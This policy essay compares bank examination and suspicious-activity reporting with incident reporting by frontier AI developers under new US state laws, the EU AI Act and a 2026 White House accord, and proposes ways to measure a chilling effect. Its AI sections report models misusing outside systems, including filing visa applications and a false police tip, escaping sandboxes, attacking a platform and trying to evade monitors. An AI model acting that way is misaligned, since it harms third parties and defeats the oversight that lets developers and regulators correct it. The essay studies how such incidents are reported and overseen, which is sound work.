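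Since the office move had nothing to do with how risky the institutions were, this is good evidence that examiners restrain banks. The accounting tricks also count against the idea that banks become more honest when nobody is checking, but they concern figures that banks sent to outsiders. Loan officers may have written more openly in internal files while no examiner was likely to read them, and the published results do not settle whether they did. In 1986 the authorities sent 250 staff into the region for six weeks of intensive examinations. Those examiners could have tested candour directly by comparing loan files from before and after the move.

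*Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what examiners gain from access. It covers 25,245 examinations of 2,593 American bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Each examination ended in a confidential rating from 1 (strong) to 5 (unsatisfactory). A prediction based on the company's accounts, its share price data where available and its previous rating explained 70–80% of the variation in ratings. The researchers treated the gap between the predicted and actual ratings as a sign of what the examiner had added through private information or judgement.

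The gap between examiners' ratings and the prediction was 0.027 grades larger when examiners visited than when they worked remotely. Most of this difference came from privately held companies, about which outsiders know least. Examiners based at least 50 miles away gave ratings 0.033 grades closer to the prediction. These results suggest that access yields information, because visits should add nothing if staff reveal nothing extra to an examiner in the building.

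The differences are very small, however. An extra 0.027 grades amounts to one more one-grade departure from the prediction in every 37 examinations, and some of that may reflect judgement rather than information. But the previous rating already includes what earlier examiners learned in private, so the study probably understates the total value of access. The results don't show that staff were frank, because an examiner on site may also notice what staff tried to leave out.

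Banks have something to lose when an examiner learns bad news. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that a rating one grade worse than predicted reduced a company's assets by 5.9%. In the simple model of a person deciding whether to report, such a rating penalises the organisation, but the employee who wrote the damaging record may never be affected.

### Speaking instead of writing

Staff who want to keep a worry from examiners can raise it in a meeting or by telephone instead of writing it down. The organisation still learns of the problem, but nobody can search for it a year later or count how often it recurs. There is very little evidence on whether bank employees do this when examiners are based at the bank.

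The closest finding is about what banks tell investors. *The Impact of Banking Regulation on Voluntary Disclosures*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 increased oversight of large American banks, their managers gave fewer estimates of future performance in the prepared part of conference calls but said more about future performance when analysts asked questions. Analysts were apparently asking for more, and the public can hear both parts of a call, so the shift may not mean that managers became more careful with prepared text than with live speech. The result shows that stricter oversight can change where people say things, but it doesn't show that employees avoid leaving written records.

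The number of pages a bank produces would not show how candid its employees are either. The Bank Policy Institute says examiners want written procedures and an audit trail for everything, so a bank under close supervision may produce more paper while its employees become more guarded. More scrutiny also does not guarantee that examiners concentrate on the right risks. Supervisors spent 25,000 hours on Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 and had 31 open findings against it at the end of the year, but only one concerned interest-rate risk management and six concerned liquidity. The bank's final overall rating was satisfactory, and it failed in March 2023.

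### Suspicious activity reports and crying wolf

Since 1996, American banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury, when they suspect that a customer is laundering money. FinCEN passes the reports to investigators. The law deliberately leaves "suspicious" vague so that criminals cannot learn the rule and avoid it. A federal statute keeps the reports secret even in lawsuits, with no exception for good cause.

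These reports describe customers' conduct, so a bank that files one is not admitting a mistake of its own. Authorities fine banks that fail to report laundering but not banks that report innocent customers. Riggs Bank paid $25 million and AmSouth Bank $50 million over missing reports. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) shows how such one-sided penalties can lead banks to report defensively, which makes all the reports less useful.

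Suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering. Its staff flag 90% of the laundering and 10% of the legitimate transfers. They therefore flag 1,080 transfers (90 + 990), of which one in 12 is laundering. Of the 8,920 they don't flag, 10 are laundering, or one in 892.

Suppose also that each report costs the bank $100, and that the authorities independently discover 10% of any laundering it fails to report. The bank files a report when

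chance of laundering × chance of discovery × fine > cost of a report

For a flagged transfer, the fine must therefore exceed $12,000, because 1/12 × 0.1 × $12,000 = $100. For an unflagged transfer, it must exceed $892,000. For the last column of the table, we assume that investigators have time to look into 500 transfers and choose them at random from the reports or, if there are no reports, from all transfers.

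| Fine for a missed case | What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering cases in the reports | Cases investigators find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below $12,000 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| $12,000 to $892,000 | Flagged transfers | 1,080 | 90 | About 42 |
| Above $892,000 | Everything | 10,000 | 100 | 5 |

With a very large fine, the bank reports every transfer. It no longer misses any laundering, but investigators find no more than they would without any reports, because the reports don't help them choose which transfers to investigate. The example leaves out the cost of checking transfers, which raises the lowest fine that works. In Takáts's full model, the authorities also decide how hard to investigate, but the result is the same.

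He proposes lower fines, a temporary exemption from fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $100 fee would double both limits, to $24,000 and $1,784,000, so a bank facing a $1 million fine would go back to reporting only flagged transfers. By contrast, if software cut the cost of a report from $100 to $10, the bank would start reporting everything once the fine exceeded $89,200.

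The model assumes that a report cannot convey how strong the bank's suspicion is. If it could, and banks graded their reports honestly, investigators would start with the most serious ones and the large number of reports would do less harm.

American figures up to 2004 fit the model. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN warned that banks increasingly saw filing as the way to avoid trouble, whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

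However, these are national totals without a control group, and they do not follow individual banks before and after a fine. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress tightened the law and investigators may have changed their priorities, and either could have affected filings or prosecutions. The pattern has continued, though. Meinzer (2025) links a sharp increase in filings to record fines on major institutions in *Know your red flags*, and describes a growing volume of reports for the authorities to handle.

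A bank that files many suspicious activity reports may be lax rather than diligent. In *Dirty Money*, Gao, Pacelli and colleagues (2022) argue that American banks under pressure to make profits adopt looser reporting policies, which attract criminal customers and so produce more suspicious activity. They found more reports in counties where banks faced stronger competition, earned less or were short of capital.

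### What happened after inspections in Italy

Italian data provide a better test of how inspections affect these reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses confidential data on 736 banks in 2012 and 2013. Inspectors visited 325 of them, and 192 inspections led to formal action, from a letter of reprimand to a request for a fine.

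Inspected banks filed an average of 22 reports a quarter before the visit and 40 afterwards, but much of that rise had other causes. A comparison with similar banks that had no inspection put the effect of inspection at about 3.6 extra reports a quarter, or 18%. The two groups' reporting had followed similar trends before the inspections, which makes the comparison more convincing.

Almost all of the effect came from inspections that led to formal action. When inspectors visited but took no action, reporting did not clearly change, though the estimate was a slight rise. Inspectors' visits therefore did not make these banks report less, at least about their customers, and did little to make them report more unless a reprimand or penalty followed. This fits the evidence from Massachusetts, where hospitals reported more when the regulator began pressing them.

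Gara and colleagues also looked for signs that banks were raising false alarms. Italian banks grade the risk of each report before sending it to the country's financial intelligence unit, which grades it independently. After inspections, low-risk and high-risk reports rose by similar amounts on the unit's grades, but on the banks' own grades high-risk reports rose by 17% and low-risk ones by only 7%. Banks may have become better at spotting laundering and believed the new cases were more serious. They may also have raised the grades to impress the authorities, which would be a form of defensive reporting that can't be detected by counting reports.

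Harsh penalties may increase the number of reports banks file without making the reports more informative. Gara and colleagues cite a comparison of the Netherlands and the United States after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Reports became more informative in the Netherlands, where supervisors relied on educating banks, while only the number of reports increased in the United States, where supervisors relied on harsh sanctions. The two countries differ in too many ways for this to be strong evidence, but it is what Takáts's model would predict.

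The Italian reports look less useful over a longer period. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from RUSI, a British security research institute, cites a study of reports filed between 2009 and 2021. One in 16 contributed relevant information to an existing criminal case, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. As filings increased, the reports appeared to become less accurate, or the authorities less able to learn from them in time.

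This does not contradict the 2012–13 results. Gara and colleagues measured the mix of reports from each bank, whereas the later study measured what investigators got out of all the reports together. If the number of reports grows faster than the number of investigators, a smaller share of reports will lead to anything, even when the reports are as good as before.

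## What the evidence implies for inspectors reading AI developers' incident logs

American bank examiners can read almost anything a bank writes down. Officials have far weaker rights to see the records of frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced AI models. Three American states have passed laws requiring these companies to report their most serious incidents, the European Union has a similar rule, and the White House demands reports although no statute requires them. In each case officials receive an account the company has prepared, and only the EU rules also let them request the underlying records.

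### Who can demand what

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline and requires reports to go to an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank regulator. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline, but requires every report to go to both the attorney general and the emergency management agency. Most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, and annual outside audits follow in 2028, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

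The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days for these reports, depending on the harm.

On 29 September 2026 leading AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Its rules resembled what the companies were already doing, as Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Ten days after the signing, the leaders of Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that immediate notification of incidents was "not optional". Their statement, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting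 mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), specifies no penalty for failing to report.

| Rule | Who reads the report | Public release | Protection for staff | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services, which may pass it on | Exempt from public records law | Against retaliation, for staff who manage critical-incident risks | Up to $1m per violation |
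| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services, which must consider passing it to the attorney general | Exempt | None in the act | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Emergency agency and attorney general | Exempt | Much as in California | Up to $1m, then up to $3m |
| EU, AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect confidential information | EU whistleblower law | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
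| White House accord and task force statement | Federal task force | No secrecy promised | None stated | None stated |

The three states define a critical safety incident in almost the same words, and the definition leaves out most near misses. Three of its four categories require actual harm: deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model, deaths or injuries after the developer loses control of one, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to provoke it.

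Under SB 53, a company reports the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. State officials will therefore read a few sentences that managers and lawyers have probably approved, rather than what engineers wrote to one another.

California's legislators said they kept the reports secret because publication could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not mention candour, and the protection is weaker than it would be under a law written to encourage candour. None of the three state laws stops an attorney general from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The exemptions also cover only the government's copy, so a court can still order the company to hand over its own.

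California and Illinois forbid retaliation against employees who disclose a catastrophic danger or a breach of the state's act, and require large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel with monthly progress updates. A Californian judge who is asked to halt retaliation must consider its chilling effect on other employees. But an engineer who logs their own mistake that harmed nobody may be disclosing neither a catastrophic danger nor a breach, in which case these laws would not protect their job. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

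### What followed disclosure in 2026

In late September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, discovered that models it was testing had misused outside systems. In one incident, a model submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. Another involved a false tip to Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. Nobody processed the applications, and the department said its systems had not been compromised. The state laws would probably not have required Anthropic to report either incident, but it told the government about the incidents in early October and published an account of several of them.

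The task force responded on 9 October and publicly called the conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent". It told Anthropic to be fully transparent with the public and the affected organisations. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency.

On 14 October the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Such demands help the agency gather evidence before possible litigation. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.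 Individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

Within a week, engineers at Anthropic saw the company report its own incidents, receive a public rebuke and then get a subpoena. AI staff could wrongly conclude that the report led to the subpoena, just as many British doctors misjudged the role of Hadiza Bawa-Garba's reflective notes. The report did not start the inquiry, which the FTC had confirmed by 30 September, but the mistaken belief would affect what staff write as much as if it were true.

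The task force's arrangement also resembles the FAA programme that American pilots' unions rejected in 1975 because the agency receiving the reports could also punish pilots. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is building the new reporting system, so the FTC may not hold the reports. But in its statement the task force does not limit which agencies may use them, and it tells companies to cooperate fully with law enforcement.

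Lawsuits add to the exposure. In late September Florida's attorney general asked a court for an injunction against OpenAI, citing press reports about security incidents. The next day a public interest law group sued the company over a breach at Hugging Face, an AI platform that OpenAI's models had attacked after escaping from a test environment. According to Curi, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws on 14 October, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

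Internal records could strengthen such cases. A memo in which an employee calls a safeguard inadequate would help plaintiffs more than any press report, and companies' lawyers presumably advise staff with that in mind.

### Access with limits on publication

In Illinois, outside auditors will be able to see more than state officials do. From 2028, an auditor with no financial ties to the developer must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The audit covers compliance with the developer's published safety framework. Because that framework must explain how the developer identifies and responds to critical incidents, an auditor could have good reason to read the incident log.

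The company must publish the auditor's report, but may first redact trade secrets and details that could endanger security. The public could therefore learn that the company had broken its own framework, but might not see the evidence and would have to trust the auditor's judgement. State officials also receive a redacted version, unlike bank examiners.

### What carries over from hospitals, aviation and banks

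Much of the older evidence concerns events that would have stayed unknown if nobody involved had reported them. AI developers record a great deal automatically, because a model's actions during a test or a task leave a transcript, much like the records at the American air traffic centres where computers logged every loss of separation. A transcript can show that a model tried to leave its sandbox, a closed environment for testing, even if nobody wants to report it. But some models have tried to evade monitoring, so even these records may have gaps.

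People still decide which recorded events matter. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The episodes included sandbox escapes, hijacked websites and attempts to bypass monitors. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from tests in which the companies tried to make the models misbehave.

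When reviewers class only a small share of episodes as incidents, a slight change in judgement has a large effect on the log. If a company reviews 20,000 episodes and classes 1% as incidents, its log gains 200 entries. If slightly stricter reviewers class only 0.5% as incidents, it gains 100, even though nobody has falsified or deleted anything. Reviewers have similar discretion over the exception for tests designed to provoke deception, because they may be able to describe a test's purpose in more than one way. This risk is therefore closer to what happened at Dallas/Fort Worth, where managers relabelled controllers' errors, than to a nurse keeping quiet about a mistake.

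The written analysis of an incident may also become less candid. A transcript shows what the model did, but not that an engineer had left a network connection open, that a colleague had warned about it, or that the team skipped a check to meet a deadline. Inspectors need those facts to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff would also need them to prove negligence. If staff discuss them only in calls or with a lawyer present, the log will list the same number of incidents but leave out those facts.

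Removing names will protect AI staff less than it protects pilots, because few companies train frontier models and perhaps only a handful of people ran a particular test. California must publish an annual summary of incidents with identifying details removed, but a description detailed enough to learn from may still reveal the company. The 2001 Danish law kept individual reports secret partly for this reason, and the study of American nuclear operators raised the same difficulty. Restricting how readers may use a report would protect staff better than anonymity would.

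AI engineers do not need a licence to work, so a regulator has less direct power over them than over a nurse or a pilot. They mainly risk being punished by their employer, which itself risks regulatory penalties, lawsuits and lost customers. The evidence on bank and hospital managers is therefore especially relevant. American hospitals often failed to pass on events they had logged, and AI developers seem most likely to fail in a similar way, by keeping frank notes internally and giving the regulator a guarded summary.

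Companies may also stop looking for incidents. Anthropic found the visa applications, the earliest from May, only in late September. California's deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so it never starts for a company that does not search its transcripts. In New York and Illinois, the deadline runs from when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. This makes it harder to put off a formal finding but does not require anyone to search. Graff Zivin and Pfaff's explanation of why hospitals invest too little in finding errors applies equally to a developer deciding how many transcripts to review.

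### Four design choices and their costs

Regulators could still require developers to report serious incidents to an agency with enforcement powers, but have near misses sent to a separate body without such powers. Norway's figures support this division, because who read the reports affected the reporting of milder events much more than the reporting of serious injury and death. In aviation, NASA serves as the separate body and can pass on urgent warnings without naming the source. In AI, such a body might receive reports of a sandbox escape that a monitor caught in time.

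The division gives companies a reason to classify serious incidents as near misses, as Pennsylvania's two-track system does for hospitals. The separate body may also fail to raise the alarm, as Norway's may have done in 2013. If only one company runs a certain kind of test, a regulator could guess which company a warning came from.

As a second safeguard, the law could bar agencies and courts from using a near-miss report against the company or the writer, while leaving them free to prove a violation from transcripts and other records. This would weaken enforcement less than the FAA's waiver did, because the waiver could block a penalty even when the agency had learned of the violation from another source. Companies would also gain little from filing defensive reports, because agencies could still use other evidence to penalize a reported violation. The drawback would be long disputes over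 whether investigators would have found the other records without the report.

State legislatures cannot make this promise for the whole country. California could bind its own attorney general, but not the FTC. RaDonda Vaught's case shows why that matters. Investigators initially took no action, but they could not stop prosecutors from using what she had told them. Congress could set limits that bind both federal and state authorities. A House discussion draft, the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026", would require frontier developers to report incidents and undergo outside audits, and would protect whistleblowers, according to a summary by the consultancy EY. Limits on how authorities use the reports would fit naturally in that draft.

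The terms would also have to be public, because a promise of protection cannot reassure engineers who are not allowed to read it. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that in early September the White House was keeping its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models confidential, and that companies that had helped to shape it were relying largely on memory. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework, mainly for transparency.

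The third choice is the penalty for concealment, and American penalties are small. The state fines apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue. The EU's maximum is at least 15 times as large.

A worked example shows how little such a fine can achieve. Let *P* be what an incident costs a company once it is known, whoever reveals it, and let *K* be the extra penalty for having concealed it. If reporting brings no other benefit or cost, the company does better to report when the chance of discovery exceeds

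*P* / (*P* + *K*)

Suppose the incident happened because the company broke its own safety framework, which is a separate violation in all three states. In California, *P* and *K* could then each be $1 million, so reporting would save the company money on average if the chance of discovery is above 50%.

| Cost once known, *P* | Extra penalty for concealment, *K* | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|
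| $1m | $1m | 50% |
| $11m, including $10m in lawsuits and lost business | $1m | 92% |
| $11m | $50m | 18% |

The second row is probably closer to the position of a company facing subpoenas and lawsuits. Legislators could improve that position by raising *K* or by reducing the part of *P* that comes from the report itself. But a very large *K* could overwhelm the agency with defensive reports like those that banks file about their customers.

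Spot checks would raise the chance of discovering incidents that a company left out of its log. An inspector would randomly sample transcripts that an automatic filter had flagged, judge which ones showed reportable events, and check whether the log included those events. If 1% of the flagged transcripts show an omitted incident, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1% do, the chance falls to 26%.

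A sample is much worse at catching a single concealed event than a habit of leaving things out. With 20,000 flagged transcripts, a sample of 300 has a 1.5% chance of including any particular one. Spot checks therefore deter habitual omission more than a single cover-up, unless inspectors sample the most serious-looking transcripts more heavily. Spot checks also expose trade secrets and perhaps users' private conversations, and they require inspectors who understand the systems. The inspectors would have to choose the sample and test the filter that flags transcripts themselves, because a company that controlled either could hide its worst cases.

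### The case for stricter enforcement

Supporters of tougher enforcement can fairly object that some of the world's best-resourced companies don't need these protections as much as a frightened nurse does. Pressure from regulators increased reporting by Massachusetts hospitals and Italian banks, and American savings and loan associations hid their weakness when supervision lapsed.

AI incidents also harm people outside the company. OpenAI's agents put 53 images from ChatGPT users online and breached an Australian government website, according to Mills. Broad immunity would leave such people to bear the harm themselves. The log may also be the best evidence that a company misled the public about its safety. All three states forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims to consumers. If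 neither the states nor the FTC could use internal records, a company could safely deceive the public as long as it logged its incidents candidly.

As scrutiny grew in autumn 2026, Curi and colleagues noted that AI companies had been publishing more accounts of misbehaving models over the previous weeks. This is weak evidence that enforcement encourages openness, because companies were also searching old records and journalists were already uncovering some incidents. But it does suggest that developers expected silence to harm them more than disclosure.

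These arguments are strong reasons to punish concealment, deception and failure to fix known hazards, but weaker reasons to punish a company more harshly because it found and reported its own mistake. A regulator could keep reading the log while adopting Graff Zivin and Pfaff's discount for companies that find their own errors, and separately forbidding those companies to punish employees for honest entries.

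### How to measure a chilling effect

Nobody yet knows whether AI developers' staff would write less candidly for an inspector, but automatic records make this easier to test than it was in hospitals. Before inspectors arrive, researchers could first define a few categories of incident, such as escapes from a sandbox, unauthorised access to an outside system, attempts to disable monitoring, and exposure of users' data. Every month, they would apply the same written criteria to a random sample of transcripts and calculate what share of the qualifying events also appeared in the log. A raw count of log entries would be almost meaningless because models and tests change quickly.

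Inspectors should start at different companies at different times. Suppose company A logs 60% of qualifying events before inspections begin and 54% afterwards, while company B, which has no inspectors yet, goes from 50% to 55% over the same months. Company A's share fell by 6 percentage points when it might otherwise have risen by 5, so the estimated effect of inspection is a fall of 11 points. When inspectors reach company B, researchers can check whether its share falls too.

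The small number of companies limits what such a trial can prove. Five companies can start in 120 possible orders. If the order is chosen at random, the chance that it matches the falls in reporting better than any of the other 119 by luck is 1 in 120. With three companies there are only six orders, so even a perfect match would happen by luck one time in six. Starting teams within each company at different times would provide more comparisons, but teams talk to one another, so those still waiting might become cautious early.

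Reviewers should also read a sample of entries without knowing when staff wrote them. They could record whether each entry gives a cause, mentions an earlier warning and admits a mistake by the writer or the writer's team. Researchers could track how many analyses the company marks as confidential legal advice. If the share of events logged stays level while admissions become rarer and legal markings more common, staff are still reporting but have become less frank.

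Researchers could test whether staff become less candid because inspectors read their logs or because they fear punishment. The same inspectors would read every team's logs, but only some teams would have a binding promise that agencies will not use their entries in enforcement. Researchers would have to ask staff whether they knew about the promise and believed it. If candour fell equally in both groups, being read would be the problem, while a fall only among teams without the promise would point to fear of enforcement.

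The new laws will not provide this comparison by themselves. New York's and Illinois's reporting duties both begin in January 2027 and apply to many of the same companies, so inspectors will have no similar group without the duty to use for comparison. A baseline from late 2026 would also include any reaction to the subpoenas and lawsuits. Transcripts and log entries from the first half of 2026 would be a better baseline, even though California's law already applied then. Companies under subpoena should have kept these records.
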